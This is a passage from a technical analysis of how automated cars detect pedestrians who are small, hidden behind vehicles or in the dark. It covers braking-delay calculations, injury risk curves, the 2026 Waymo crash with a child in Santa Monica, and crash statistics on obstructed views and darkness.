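Detectors miss children about 1.3 to 1.4 times as often as adults, according to Khoshkdahan and colleagues, who cite Brandao's *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms* (2019) for the figure. Children's smaller size alone might explain the difference. A 1.1-metre child at 20 metres is about as tall in the image as a 1.8-metre adult at 33 metres, and detectors miss more people at 33 metres than at 20.

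To isolate the effect of age, researchers would have to compare children and adults of the same pixel height. Any remaining difference could come from children's proportions, their postures or their rarity in training images. At night, though, matching by pixel height would favour the children because they would be closer to the headlights.

Children are also more often hidden. A bonnet 90 centimetres high, directly in front of a pedestrian, covers half of a 1.8-metre adult but more than four-fifths of a 1.1-metre child. Comparing age groups without matching their occlusion levels would therefore attribute some of the effect of parked cars to age. For road safety, the most important comparison is between a child and an adult at the same place on the same road, where the child has all these disadvantages at once. Some adults share these disadvantages. In their survey of camera-based detection,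 Zhang and colleagues name a low profile as a reason that detectors miss wheelchair users.

If AEB worked especially badly for small children, cars with AEB should make up an unusually large share of the cars that hit them. Crash records don't show this pattern. In the PARTS data from 2026, cars with AEB made up 25.2% of all cars in frontal crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and similar road users. The share was 20.6% when the person hit was aged 4 to 9, 29.3% for ages 15 to 19 and 28.8% for people over 64. Most teenagers aged 15 to 19 are about as tall as adults, so size can't explain their high share. PARTS suggests that they may take more risks and appear in front of the car with less warning.

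This is weak evidence that small children are as well protected as adults. Only 233 crashes involved children aged 4 to 9, and there is no comparison group for the age of the person hit. Cars on the streets where children play may be older and less likely to have AEB.

The evidence on skin tone is more limited. Khoshkdahan and colleagues cite Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern's *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection* (2019) as finding that precision was 2.8% lower for darker-skinned people in low light. This figure measures precision rather than recall, so it doesn't show how many more people were missed. A difference is physically plausible because darker skin reflects less light and can blend into a dark background. But clothing covers most of the body, and the face of a 43-pixel pedestrian is only about five pixels tall. A fair test would have to compare people in similar clothes, at similar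 distances and in similar light.

It would also need many of them, because at a recall of around 80%, a difference of 2.8 percentage points can be distinguished from chance only with about 1,600 people in each group. Khoshkdahan and colleagues also cite *Bias Behind the Wheel*, a 2025 study by Li and colleagues, which found stronger demographic biases at night but had fewer than 5,000 labelled pedestrians in each dataset. Dividing these by skin tone and then by lighting leaves much smaller groups, so the size of any disparity in the dark is still poorly known.

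## How a late detection becomes a collision

A detector that misses a person in one frame often finds them in a later one, and the delay does no harm if the person is far away. Even a short delay matters when someone first comes into view only a few metres ahead, such as a child who runs out from behind a parked van. Whether the car hits the child then depends on its speed, its distance from the child and a detection delay of a few tenths of a second.

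### From hidden to in the car's path

Suppose a van is parked at the kerb, and a child is heading for the road half a metre in front of its bumper. A car 1.8 metres wide, with a camera in the middle, comes up from behind the van and will pass it with one metre to spare. The van hides the child from the camera until part of her crosses the straight line that runs from the camera past the van's front corner on the road side.

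Similar triangles show where this happens. If the camera's line of travel is $c$ metres to the side of the van, the camera is $L$ metres short of the child's path, and the child crosses $g$ metres beyond the van, she comes into view at a sideways distance from the camera's line of

$$y = \frac{cL}{L-g}$$

Here $c$ is 1.9 metres, half the car's width plus the clearance. With the camera 9 metres away, $y$ is about 2.0 metres. The side of the car is 0.9 metres from the camera's line, so the child is 1.1 metres from the car's path. She covers that distance in about 0.75 seconds walking at 1.5 metres per second, or just under 0.4 seconds running at 3 metres per second.

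She is partly visible for even less time. Seen from the side, a child is roughly 30 centimetres wide, so she comes fully into view after moving that far, which takes 0.2 seconds at a walk and 0.1 at a run. A camera that takes ten frames a second captures one or two frames while she is partly hidden. Behind a tall van, a detector's poor recall on heavily occluded people therefore delays detection by a frame or two.

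The same failure to recognise a partly hidden child can delay detection much longer when she is standing behind an ordinary parked car. Her head shows above the bonnet, and she may stand there for several seconds before stepping out. A detector that recognised her from her head alone would give the approaching car those seconds to slow down.

The car has a distance $D$ in which to brake, measured from its front bumper to the conflict point when the child first appears. If it doesn't brake, it hits her only if it arrives while she is crossing its path. At 30 km/h, this happens when $D$ is between about 3 and 8 metres for the running child and between about 6 and 16 metres for the walking one. A closer car passes in front of her, and a more distant one passes behind her. These distances depend on the clearance, the gap in front of the van and the two speeds, and a better detector can't change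 them.

### Delay and impact speed

The car keeps its speed $v$ for a delay $\tau$ and then brakes at a constant rate $a$. It covers $v\tau$ metres before braking, which leaves $D - v\tau$ metres. Braking over that distance takes $2a(D - v\tau)$ off the square of the speed, so

$$v_{\text{impact}} = \sqrt{v^2 - 2a(D - v\tau)}$$

If the expression under the root is negative, the car stops in time. If $v\tau$ is larger than $D$, the car reaches the child before it starts to brake and hits her at full speed. The delay runs from the child's first appearance to firm braking, and includes taking the picture, detecting her, deciding to brake and building up brake pressure.

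With $D$ at 7 metres and hard braking on a dry road, at 8 m/s², the formula gives these impact speeds:

| Speed of the car | Delay 0.2 s | Delay 0.4 s | Delay 0.6 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 km/h | stops | stops | stops |
| 30 km/h | stops | 12 km/h | 22 km/h |
| 40 km/h | 25 km/h | 33 km/h | 39 km/h |

Small delays have large effects because a braking car loses most of its speed in the last part of the stopping distance. A car travelling at 30 km/h needs 4.3 metres to stop, and halfway through that distance it is still doing 21 km/h. At an initial speed of 30 km/h, the car can stop before reaching the child if the delay is no more than 0.32 seconds. At 20 km/h, the limit is 0.91 seconds. At 40 km/h, the car hits the child at 12 km/h even with no delay.

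The table compares cars that are equally far away when the child appears. If the cars were instead the same travel time away from her, the faster one would start 9.3 metres away. With a delay of 0.2 seconds, it would hit her at 11 km/h, while the slower one would still stop.

Wet roads remove most of the margin. If the car can brake at only 5 m/s², it needs 6.9 of the 7 metres to stop from 30 km/h, and with a 0.2-second delay it hits the pedestrian at 14 km/h.

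### How recall turns into delay

If a detector finds the child with probability $p$ in each frame, independently of the other frames, the first detection takes $1/p$ frames on average. At ten frames a second, that is 0.11 seconds for a recall of 0.9 and 0.33 seconds for a recall of 0.3.

The average understates the danger because a few long waits cause the worst impacts. Suppose the car at 30 km/h needs only another 0.1 seconds to decide and apply the brakes. It then stops in time only if the detector finds the child in one of the first two frames, which has probability $1-(1-p)^2$. If the detector misses the child in all of the first four frames, the impact speed is at least 22 km/h.

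| Recall per frame | Average wait | Chance of stopping | Chance of hitting at 22 km/h or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.11 s | 99% | 0.01% |
| 0.5 | 0.20 s | 75% | 6% |
| 0.3 | 0.33 s | 51% | 24% |

Many systems wait for a second detection before braking, to filter out brief false alarms. Such a system would need to find the child in both of the first two frames to stop in time. The chance of stopping falls to $p^2$, which is 81% at a recall of 0.9 and only 9% at 0.3. Waiting for confirmation therefore reduces the chance of stopping much more when recall is low.

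Misses tend to persist from one frame to the next, so real frames aren't independent. In the extreme case, a recall of 0.3 could mean the detector finds the same 30% of children in every frame and never finds the other 70%. The car would then stop for 30% of the children instead of 51%, and hit the rest without braking. The GateTrace results suggest that persistent misses are common among people who stay mostly hidden.

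A child running into the open, though, may be partly hidden in the first frame but in full view by the second. If recall is 0.3 in the first frame and 0.9 in the second, the car stops 93% of the time. Raising recall in the first frame to 0.9 increases this to 99%. For a walking child who is partly hidden in both frames, raising recall from 0.3 to 0.9 in both increases it from 51% to 99%. Better recall on occluded people therefore helps most when the occlusion lasts and the car still has just enough room to stop.

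### Impact speed and injury

The best current American figures come from Monfort and Mueller (2024), in *A modern injury risk curve for pedestrian injury in the United States*. They analysed 202 crashes in which the front of a vehicle hit a pedestrian aged 16 or over, most of them in Michigan between 2015 and 2022. Crash databases contain too many severe cases, so they weighted their sample to match the mix of injuries in national police records. The risk of serious injury reached 10% at an impact speed of 24 km/h and 50% at 49 km/h. The risk of death reached 50% at 68 km/h.

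Their formulas give the adult risks below, for a person of average age and a vehicle of average height. The last column shows the risk for a child 138 centimetres tall, using a separate formula for children from *Development of an Injury Risk Curve for Child Pedestrians in the U.S.* (Haus and Gabler, 2019).

| Impact speed | Adult, moderate injury or worse | Adult, serious or worse | Adult, death | Child, serious or worse |
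|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 km/h | 13% | 4% | 0.1% | 4% |
| 22 km/h | 26% | 9% | 0.3% | 11% |
| 25 km/h | 31% | 11% | 0.4% | 14% |
| 30 km/h | 41% | 16% | 0.8% | 22% |
| 40 km/h | 61% | 33% | 3% | 45% |

IIHS's *Vehicle height compounds dangers of speed for pedestrians* (2024) classes injuries such as a simple broken bone or a concussion as moderate, and injuries such as a bone that breaks through the skin as serious.

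For the car at 30 km/h, increasing the delay from 0.4 to 0.6 seconds raises a child's risk of serious injury from about 4% to about 11%. With a delay of 0.2 seconds, the car would have avoided the impact.

The figures for low speeds are the least certain. Only about a quarter of the crashes Monfort and Mueller studied happened below 19 km/h, and people often don't report a bump that hurts nobody, so police records probably overstate the risk of injury. *Representative Pedestrian Collision Injury Risk Distributions for a Dense-Urban US ODD* (Campolettano, Scanlon and Victor) uses a German curve that puts the risk of at least a moderate injury at 25% for an impact at 12 km/h, almost twice the American figure. The two curves nearly agree on serious injuries at that speed, at 3% and 4%.

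At higher speeds the American curve is steeper, mainly because American vehicles are taller. Between 24 and 56 km/h, the risk of serious injury rises from 9% to 52% with a car of median height, and from 11% to 91% with a median pickup. Below about 30 km/h, vehicle height made little difference to the adults in the sample. That may not hold for children, whom Monfort and Mueller left out because a bonnet that hits an adult's hip can hit a child's chest or head.

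The child formula is based on 93 American cases from the 1990s, 23 of them with serious or fatal injuries. Haus and Gabler found no significant difference between a 138-centimetre child and a 30-year-old adult, but a real difference could easily go undetected in so few cases. In *Passenger and heavy vehicle collisions with pedestrians*, Schubert, Babisch and colleagues studied 2,524 frontal collisions from Germany and found that children had a higher risk of injury than young adults. The German study is stronger evidence, so the adult columns probably understate the danger to a child.

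### The Santa Monica crash

On 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo taxi hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The crash closely matches the textbook case and led to a dispute about how to judge a car's reaction to someone it couldn't have seen earlier.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal crash investigator, published preliminary facts on 3 March in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), which relies on video from a school surveillance camera and from the car. At about 8:30 a.m., in clear weather, the taxi was empty, having just dropped off a passenger in front of the school. It turned left at a stop sign and drove north at 17 mph (27 km/h).

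Five vehicles were queuing in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the last one by its right rear door, on the side away from the taxi. She then crossed quickly between that vehicle and the large SUV ahead, a Chevrolet Suburban. The taxi braked but hit her near its front right headlight. She fell, then walked to the kerb. She reported minor injuries and didn't need an ambulance.

The taxi hit the girl near its right headlight. She had come from its left, so she had already crossed most of its width. If the taxi had been going slightly slower, she might have got clear.

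The girl was in a school zone with a 25 mph (40 km/h) limit, about 12 metres past the end of a 15 mph (24 km/h) zone. Axios' *Feds investigating after Waymo robotaxi hits a child near a school* (2026) reports that, according to police, she had crossed away from the crosswalk and the crossing guard. The NTSB's preliminary account doesn't give the speed at impact or when she first came into view.

Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* states that the car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph (10 km/h) before contact. It adds that, according to the company's peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph (23 km/h). The child formula gives a risk of serious injury of about 3% at 6 mph and 11% at 14 mph.

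The difference between the two speeds comes from a short delay. At 8 m/s², braking from 17 to 6 mph takes 3.2 metres, and braking from 17 to 14 mph takes 1.2 metres. The model driver therefore starts braking two metres, or about a quarter of a second, later, which is a believable advantage for a computer over a person.

Waymo's figures also show that a slightly lower speed would have been enough to avoid the collision. For any given braking rate, the distance needed to slow from one speed to another depends on the difference of their squares, and 17² − 6² is 253, or nearly 16². So the distance in which the taxi slowed from 17 to 6 mph would have brought a car doing just under 16 mph to a standstill. At 15 mph, which was the speed limit 12 metres earlier, the taxi would have stopped short of the girl if she had appeared at the same distance.

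The human model doesn't account for this possibility. Waymo's statement doesn't name the model, but Koopman, a specialist in self-driving car safety, thinks it is similar to the company's NIEON model, which represents an unimpaired driver with eyes on the conflict. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues explain in *Collision avoidance effectiveness of an automated driving system* that NIEON copies the automated car's behaviour until the conflict begins. The simulated human would therefore reach the Suburban at 17 mph, as the taxi did.

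That is a sensible way to isolate reactions, but it can't show whether a careful parent would have been driving past the queue at 10 mph. In 16 simulated conflicts based on fatal crashes in Arizona, the Waymo system prevented 12 collisions and NIEON prevented 10.

Koopman argues in *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?* that such a driver would have slowed before any child appeared, because children running out between cars are an ordinary part of school drop-off. He also says in Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026) that young drivers have quicker reflexes than old ones but much worse safety records.

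The taxi was well below the limit, but it may still have been accelerating after the turn, in which case 17 mph is little evidence of caution. Riggs, who studies autonomous vehicles at the University of San Francisco, points out in KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School* that many human drivers ignore the limit in school zones. The taxi probably did well on both speed and reaction compared with those drivers, but only its reaction was good compared with a careful driver's.

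The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the road safety regulator, is also investigating whether the car showed appropriate caution, given the time of day and the children nearby. The document that opened its inquiry, *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), describes the SUV as double-parked, whereas the NTSB later described a queue at a stop sign. NHTSA also asked Waymo how its cars recognise school zones and groups of children, and requested video of the 30 seconds before contact, according to the questions included in Waymo's published reply.

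No finding on the cause has followed, and NTSB's *Automated Driving Systems Investigations* lists the case as ongoing. In June 2026, Waymo and TU Delft published ReD, a newer model of a careful human driver. According to Waymo (2026), it can represent a driver who anticipates a risk and avoids entering the conflict, as well as one who brakes or swerves in response. Waymo's announcement doesn't mention the Santa Monica crash, but a simulation that started ReD at the stop sign instead of beside the Suburban could test Koopman's argument directly.

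### Slowing down for someone who may be there

Better image recognition couldn't have found the girl while the Suburban hid her completely. A car can still protect hidden people by driving as if someone might step out.

The sight-line geometry gives a simple rule for the speed. Let $T$ be the time between a child's first appearance and the moment she enters the car's path. If the car is less than $vT$ away when she appears, it can drive past before she gets there, although she may still run into its side. If it is further away, it has to be able to stop. The hardest case is a car exactly $vT$ away, and it can stop if $v\tau + v^2/2a$ is no more than $vT$. Rearranging gives

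$$v \le 2a(T-\tau)$$

With braking at 8 m/s², the limits are roughly these:

| Child and clearance | $T$ | Safe speed, delay 0.2 s | Safe speed, delay 0.3 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running, car passes 1 m from the van | 0.4 s | 12 km/h | 6 km/h |
| Running, car passes 2 m from the van | 0.7 s | 29 km/h | 23 km/h |
| Walking, car passes 1 m from the van | 0.75 s | 32 km/h | 26 km/h |

Moving one metre further from the parked van more than doubles the car's safe speed when a child might run out, and it adds no travel time if the road is wide enough. Each tenth of a second of delay lowers the safe speed by about 6 km/h. A faster detector therefore has some value even for people who are still hidden, because the car can pass them at a higher speed and still stop if they appear.

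A car that always allowed for a running child would have to drive very slowly. On a 300-metre street lined with parked vehicles, the trip would take 90 seconds at 12 km/h instead of 36 at 30 km/h. Drivers behind it would lose the same time, and some would overtake where they couldn't see.

Campolettano and colleagues used dashboard cameras in ordinary vehicles to record about 66 million miles of driving on local streets in Los Angeles, and found 42 collisions with pedestrians, or about one per 2.5 million kilometres. Slowing from 30 to 12 km/h adds three minutes per kilometre, so a fleet that did this everywhere would spend roughly 125,000 extra hours for each collision prevented, even if the slower speed prevented all of them. Many of those pedestrians were presumably in plain view, so the extra time per collision with a hidden pedestrian would be higher.

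Slowing only where collisions are most likely causes far less delay for each collision prevented. If 1% of the distance accounted for 20% of the collisions, the delay would fall to about 6,000 hours per collision prevented. That 20% is invented, but it is not absurd for streets outside schools. To slow selectively, the car needs to estimate how likely it is that someone is behind each obstacle. It can use the time of day, a school on the map, an open car door or a queue of parents, all of which would have been reasons to slow down in Santa Monica.

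A planner typically handles this by placing an imaginary pedestrian at the edge of each hidden area, giving that pedestrian a probability and a range of speeds, and comparing the expected harm at different driving speeds with the time lost. The probabilities matter more than the geometry, because a planner that treats every gap as equally dangerous will either slow to a crawl at all of them or not slow down at any.

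Some researchers train networks to predict hidden pedestrians from the visible scene. *Occlusion-Aware Image and Video Perception for Vulnerable Road User Detection* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 96 studies of occlusion and found much less evidence on fully hidden people than on partly visible ones. Studies of hidden people usually report an F1 score, which combines precision and recall. It shows how often the predictions were right, but not whether they came early enough to change the car's speed.

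Such predictions would also raise many false alarms on an ordinary street. Suppose one gap in a thousand hides a child about to step out, and a network flags 80% of those gaps and 5% of the empty ones. Then fewer than 2% of its warnings are correct. Braking hard for each warning would be intolerable, but slowing by a few km/h might be worthwhile.

### Remembered people and borrowed views

A car needs far less guesswork about a hidden pedestrian if it detected them a moment earlier. If a child walks behind a van and the planner keeps a record of her, it can slow the car for that van only. Ordinary tracking software often discards this information. Feng and colleagues note that a tracker can lose a hidden person for several frames and then give them a new identity when they reappear. The car then has no record of the child's earlier movement, even if it had detected her running towards the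 road.

A car's record of a pedestrian it can no longer detect becomes less useful with time. A child who can run at 3 metres per second could be anywhere within 6 metres of her last detected position after two seconds, and within 15 metres after five. The car needs to keep the record long enough to preserve the warning, but not so long that it slows down for someone who has gone indoors. In Santa Monica, the girl got out on the far side of her vehicle, so the taxi may have had little or no earlier data on her.

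Another camera may have a better view. A roadside unit on a lamp post can look down over parked vehicles, and an oncoming car's camera can cover gaps that are hidden from the approaching car. Either could radio the approaching car the position and speed of each person it detects. A warning one second before the child comes into view helps far more than any likely improvement in the detector. At 30 km/h, it adds 8.3 metres to the 7 metres in the earlier example, and the car can then stop in time with a delay of up to 1.3 seconds. At 40 km/h, the car can stop in time with a delay of up to 0.9 seconds, whereas without the warning it couldn't have done so however quickly it reacted.

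The warning has to be accurate as well as early. If a message takes 0.2 seconds to arrive, a running child has moved 60 centimetres by then. If errors in the sender's and receiver's estimates of their own positions add up to a metre, a child waiting safely on the pavement can seem to be at the edge of the car's path. The receiving car also has to assess how reliable the message is, since a faulty or malicious sender could make it brake when no one is there.

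These errors matter less if the car responds to a warning by slowing gently and brakes hard only for people its own sensors confirm. Driving at 20 km/h instead of 30 adds less than two seconds over 30 metres. If a child appears 7 metres ahead, the car can then wait up to 0.9 seconds before braking and still stop in time, compared with 0.3 seconds at 30 km/h.

Sharing between cars also depends on how many have the equipment. If 10% of cars can send and receive, both cars in an encounter have it only 1% of the time. If 50% can, the figure is 25%. A roadside unit needs only the approaching car to have a receiver, so it helps 10% of cars in the first case and 50% in the second, but it covers a single site, and someone has to pay for it and maintain it. Schools are obvious places to start. The school in Santa Monica already had a surveillance camera filming the street, and investigators received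 its footage after the crash.

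## How much of the road risk lies in the hardest cases

Roadside cameras, slower driving past parked vans and better detectors all protect people who are barely visible to a car, or not visible at all. How much harm these measures could prevent depends on how often those people are the ones who get hurt. Detectors miss hidden people much more often than visible ones, but that doesn't necessarily mean hidden people account for most of the risk, because a miss causes harm only if the car then hits the person.

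### From misses to harm

For a visibility bin $b$, the risk is a product of four factors:

$$R_b = N_b \times m_b \times c_b \times s_b$$

$N_b$ is the number of people in the bin whom the car encounters, $m_b$ is the miss rate, $c_b$ is the chance that the car hits someone it failed to detect, and $s_b$ is the average harm per collision. Dividing $R_b$ by the total over all bins gives the bin's share of the risk.

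Suppose a car passes 900 clearly visible pedestrians and 100 heavily occluded ones, and its detector has a recall of 0.98 for the visible group and 0.50 for the occluded group. It misses 18 visible pedestrians and 50 occluded ones. Overall recall is 93.2%, but the occluded pedestrians, who are a tenth of the total, account for 50 of the 68 misses, or 74%.

If every miss were equally dangerous, the hidden group would also account for 74% of the risk. But many hidden people are standing on the pavement behind a parked car and don't intend to cross. If a missed hidden person is only a fifth as likely to be hit as a missed visible one, the 50 hidden misses count as 10, and the hidden share of the risk falls to 36%. However, someone who steps out from behind a van often can't see the approaching car either. If a missed hidden person is twice as likely to be hit as a missed visible one, the share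 rises to 85%. The hidden group accounts for more than half of the risk whenever a missed hidden person is more than 0.36 times as likely to be hit as a missed visible one.

The share of missed people who are hidden also depends on the miss rates. On KITTI, Onyenweaku and colleagues measured miss rates of 3% for fully visible people and 27% for largely occluded people. At those rates, the car would miss 27 people from each group, so hidden people would make up 50% of the misses. Researchers can measure miss rates on labelled images, but a single image doesn't show whether the person and the car are about to meet. This third factor is therefore much less certain, and whether the claim is true depends on it.

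Crash records contain some information about it. Neurohr, Westhofen and colleagues (2023), in *Advances on the Criticality Analysis for Automated Driving Systems*, describe a similar formula for human drivers. It multiplies the chance that a hazard such as occlusion is present, the chance of a crash when it is present, and the chance that the crash causes a given injury. Nobody knows how often occlusion is present in ordinary driving, but the first two factors can be rewritten:

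$$P(\text{occlusion}) \times P(\text{crash} \mid \text{occlusion}) = P(\text{crash}) \times P(\text{occlusion} \mid \text{crash})$$

The right-hand side uses only the overall crash rate and the share of crashes that involved occlusion, so the method gives the total harm associated with occlusion without counting the hidden people who were not harmed.

Crash shares can test whether hidden people account for most of the harm, but they can't separate the factors behind it or show how dangerous each miss is. If 41% of an automated car's collisions involved hidden people, that would fit the example above, with a missed hidden person a quarter as likely to be hit as a missed visible one. It would fit equally well if recall on hidden people were 0.80 and a missed hidden person were about 0.6 times as likely to be hit as a missed visible one.

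### Obstructed views among injured pedestrians

The most detailed figures come from the German In-Depth Accident Study (GIDAS), which reconstructs crashes that injured someone. In *From Data to Road Safety Advancing Car-to-Pedestrian AEB Test Scenarios*, Petersson, Ryrberg and colleagues used GIDAS to study crashes in which the car was going straight and the pedestrian was crossing its path. Something obstructed the view in 41% of the 1,017 such crashes from 2003 to 2022 (25% with the pedestrian coming from the right and 16% from the left).

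They also examined 275 crossing crashes reported to a Swedish insurer between 2019 and 2024. Among the crashes where the pedestrian's direction was known, 37% involved an obstruction, 40% didn't, and the rest were unclear from the insurer's files. Excluding the unclear cases raises the obstructed share to 48%.

These percentages cover only straight crossing crashes, which make up 52% of car–pedestrian crashes in the weighted German data and 53% in the Swedish data. Obstructed crossing crashes are therefore about a fifth of all car–pedestrian crashes in both countries. The total share involving obstructions is higher if they also contributed to crashes where cars were turning or reversing.

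Using the same German database, Feifel, Erdem and colleagues at the car-parts supplier Continental found that stationary objects hid 34% of crossing pedestrians two seconds before impact (*Reducing Fatalities in Road Crashes in Japan, Germany, and USA with V2X-Enhanced-ADAS*). That figure excludes pedestrians hidden by moving traffic. Petersson and colleagues studied 140 crossing crashes from several sources in detail and found obstructions in 67. Moving or temporarily stopped vehicles were the obstruction in 32 of those crashes, and parked vehicles in only 12. A queue of cars, like the one in Santa Monica, may therefore be a more common obstruction than the textbook parked van, although the team didn't choose the 140 crashes at random.

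Two seconds is also a long time for an automatic brake. At 50 km/h on a dry road, a car that starts braking hard after 0.3 seconds can still stop for a person who comes into view 1.2 seconds before the car would hit them. Some of the 34% were presumably in view by then. The figure measures how often an obstruction shortens the warning time, and an obstruction makes a crash unavoidable less often than that.

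*Accident risk of parking for pedestrians and cyclists*, from the German insurers' research body UDV, describes a project covering more than 27,000 crashes in 46 cities. Parking played a part in almost one in five urban crashes that injured a pedestrian or cyclist. In more than half of those, the connection was indirect, mostly because parked vehicles blocked the view. This suggests that parked vehicles hide the victim in about a tenth of urban crashes that injure pedestrians or cyclists. Most of the pedestrians affected had come out from behind legally parked vehicles, so stricter parking enforcement wouldn't remove the problem.

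American police records give a much lower share. *Crash Avoidance Needs and Countermeasure Profiles for Safety Applications* (Swanson, Yanagisawa and colleagues, 2016) covers crashes from 2011 and 2012 in which a car, van, SUV or light pickup hit a pedestrian. The driver's view was obstructed in 13% of them, even though the definition of an obstruction includes glare, rain, bends in the road and dirty windscreens. When the vehicle was going straight and the pedestrian was crossing, the share was 17%, still less than half of the German figure.

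American streets may have fewer obstructions, but how people record crashes probably explains part of the difference. A police officer fills in a form, whereas the GIDAS team reconstructs the scene. UDV noticed a similar effect within Germany, where the official category for crashes involving parked vehicles made parking look much less important than the written descriptions did.

PEDSAFE's *Definitions of Pedestrian Crash Types*, an American guide for traffic engineers, defines a "dart/dash" crash, often known as a "dart-out", as one in which a pedestrian walks or runs into the road and the driver may have been unable to see them until the last instant. A crash of this type therefore didn't necessarily involve a pedestrian emerging from behind an obstacle. The "multiple threat" type, in which a car in one lane stops for a pedestrian and a car in the next lane hits them, leaves the same uncertainty,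 because the stopped car may or may not have blocked the view.

Dart/dash would be a misleading measure of occlusion. In Swanson and colleagues' data, 23% of crashes involved a dart or dash, but only 6% of all crashes involved both a dart or dash and a recorded obstruction. In most of the other dart/dash crashes, a pedestrian ran into the road in plain view. Another 7% of all crashes involved an obstruction but no dart or dash.

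Huseyin (2024), in *Parked cars a major factor in road collisions, survey reveals*, reports that parked or stationary vehicles affecting drivers' vision were recorded as a factor in nearly 1,500 British collisions in 2023, compared with 1,770 for dazzling sun and 1,307 for rain, sleet, snow or fog. The figures come from an online parking company's analysis of government data and cover all road users, so they don't give a share for pedestrians.

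### Injuries behind obstacles, deaths in the dark

In the European Union, 98% of the people who die in pedestrian crashes are pedestrians, according to the European Commission's *Facts and Figures Pedestrians* (2023). The severity factor therefore depends almost entirely on what happens to the pedestrian. Swanson and colleagues give each crash type's share of all crashes, an average of 62,900 a year, and its share of the 3,337 that were fatal. Dividing the fatal share by the overall share shows how deadly each type was relative to the average crash.

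| Circumstance | Share of all crashes | Share of fatal crashes | Fatal crashes per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daylight | 58% | 20% | 1.8 |
| Dark, street lights | 30% | 40% | 7 |
| Dark, no street lights recorded | 8% | 36% | 24 |
| Driver's view obstructed | 13% | 8% | 3.3 |
| Dart/dash | 23% | 17% | 4 |
| Dart/dash and obstructed view | 6% | 2% | 1.8 |

The last column is approximate because the published percentages are rounded, but the differences are too large for rounding to explain. A crash on an unlit road was about 13 times as likely to be fatal as one in daylight. About 3.3 of every 100 crashes with an obstructed view were fatal, compared with 5.6 of every 100 other crashes.

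In the worked example, this difference lowers the hidden group's share of deaths. If missed hidden people are as likely to be hit as missed visible ones, the hidden group accounts for 74% of collisions but only 62% of deaths. If they are a fifth as likely to be hit, the hidden group accounts for 24% of deaths.

The German figures point the same way, but less clearly. Neurohr and colleagues report on 15,417 urban injury crashes involving a car, including crashes between cars. Occlusion was present in 22.9% and ranked eighth among 116 hazards by number of associated injury crashes. About 17% of the occlusion crashes caused at least a serious injury, close to the 18% for crashes in which another road user violated the right of way. But only about six of the 2,978 occlusion crashes were fatal (0.21%), compared with 0.52% of the right-of-way crashes. With so few fatal crashes, chance could account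 for much of that gap.

Petersson and colleagues examined 24 fatal crossing crashes in Sweden and found an obstruction in 13, which is harder to reconcile with the American pattern. Signposts or fences were the obstruction in six of those 13, and a post usually hides much less of a person than a van does. The sample wasn't random, so it can't establish what share of deaths involve an obstruction, but it is a reason not to assume the American 8% applies everywhere.

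The link between darkness and deaths is much better established. NHTSA's *Pedestrians* reports that 76% of American pedestrian deaths in 2024 happened in the dark, 20% in daylight and the rest at dawn or dusk. The daylight share was also 20% in the 2011–2012 data. GHSA (2026), the association of state highway safety offices, projects 6,732 pedestrian deaths for 2025, 7% fewer than in 2024. If 76% of those deaths also happened in the dark, that would be about 5,100 people.

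European figures are patchier, but they also show that darkness is more common among deaths than among injuries. Of 79 Swedish deaths in straight crossing crashes between 2009 and 2016, 57% occurred at night, dusk or dawn, compared with 42% of the Swedish insurer's crashes and 28% of the German injury crashes. The difference within Sweden may partly reflect the different years. *European project AsPeCSS* (Wisch, Seiniger and colleagues, 2013) used German and British records and likewise found that a high proportion of the pedestrians killed or seriously injured by cars were hit in the dark.

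Crashes in the dark are not necessarily caused by darkness, since cars often go faster at night and more of the people involved have been drinking. In Swanson and colleagues' data, 19% of the pedestrians in fatal crashes were impaired, mostly by alcohol, compared with 6% in all crashes. Qin, Cherry and colleagues (2025), in *Countermeasures to Improve Pedestrian Visibility to Tall Vehicles*, modelled injury severity in 101,778 crashes from Wisconsin, Tennessee and Florida. They found that severe injuries were associated with poor lighting, but also with high speeds, impaired drivers and older pedestrians.

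Police reports provide a stricter test. Officers can record that a pedestrian was "not visible" because of dark clothing, poor light or a blocked view, and they did so in 4% of all crashes and 19% of fatal ones. In most of those fatal crashes the pedestrian hadn't darted into the road, so many of them were probably in the car's path, or walking towards it, for some time before the impact. Poor visibility therefore probably contributed to between a fifth and three-quarters of American pedestrian deaths. The range is wide because officers presumably fail to record some cases, and many deaths at night would have happened in daylight too.

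### Ages and speeds

Children and teenagers make up a larger share of the injured than of the dead. In the American data, people aged 11 to 20 were involved in more crashes than any other ten-year age group. Fatal crashes were most common at ages 51 to 60 and rare among children aged 6 to 10. The National Safety Council found that pedestrians made up 18% of traffic deaths in 2024, and 20% or more among people aged 35 to 74.

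Obstructions probably account for a larger share of crashes among children, since a parked car hides more of a small person. In one typical British crash, a smaller pedestrian crosses from the kerb while something at least partly blocks the driver's view, and in another, an adult crosses in poor light or bad weather. But the German, Swedish and American figures don't break obstruction down by age. The evidence is consistent with the idea that obstructed crashes mostly injure children in towns while crashes in the dark mostly kill adults, but it isn't a direct test of that idea.

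Speed helps explain why obstructed crashes kill less often. In Germany, 95% of the straight crossing crashes happened on roads with limits of 50 km/h or less. Petersson and colleagues also analysed reconstructions of 471 such crashes, in which the average impact speed was 33 km/h when the pedestrian came from the right and 39 km/h when they came from the left. Impacts at those speeds cause many serious injuries but relatively few deaths.

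Low speed limits don't prevent all deaths, since 95% of the Swedish deaths in crossing crashes happened on roads with limits of 50 km/h or less. The American pattern, in which a third of fatal crashes happen on dark roads without recorded street lighting, may therefore not hold in countries where more people die on lit urban streets.

In the reconstructions, the drivers' hardest braking averaged 1.4 m/s² for pedestrians coming from the right and 1.8 m/s² for those from the left, while a car on a dry road can reach about 8 m/s². Many drivers therefore can't have braked hard. Nothing blocked the view of more than half of these pedestrians, so late human reactions presumably caused many of the crashes, and a camera that detected the pedestrians sooner could have prevented some of them.

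### Where a driver and a camera differ

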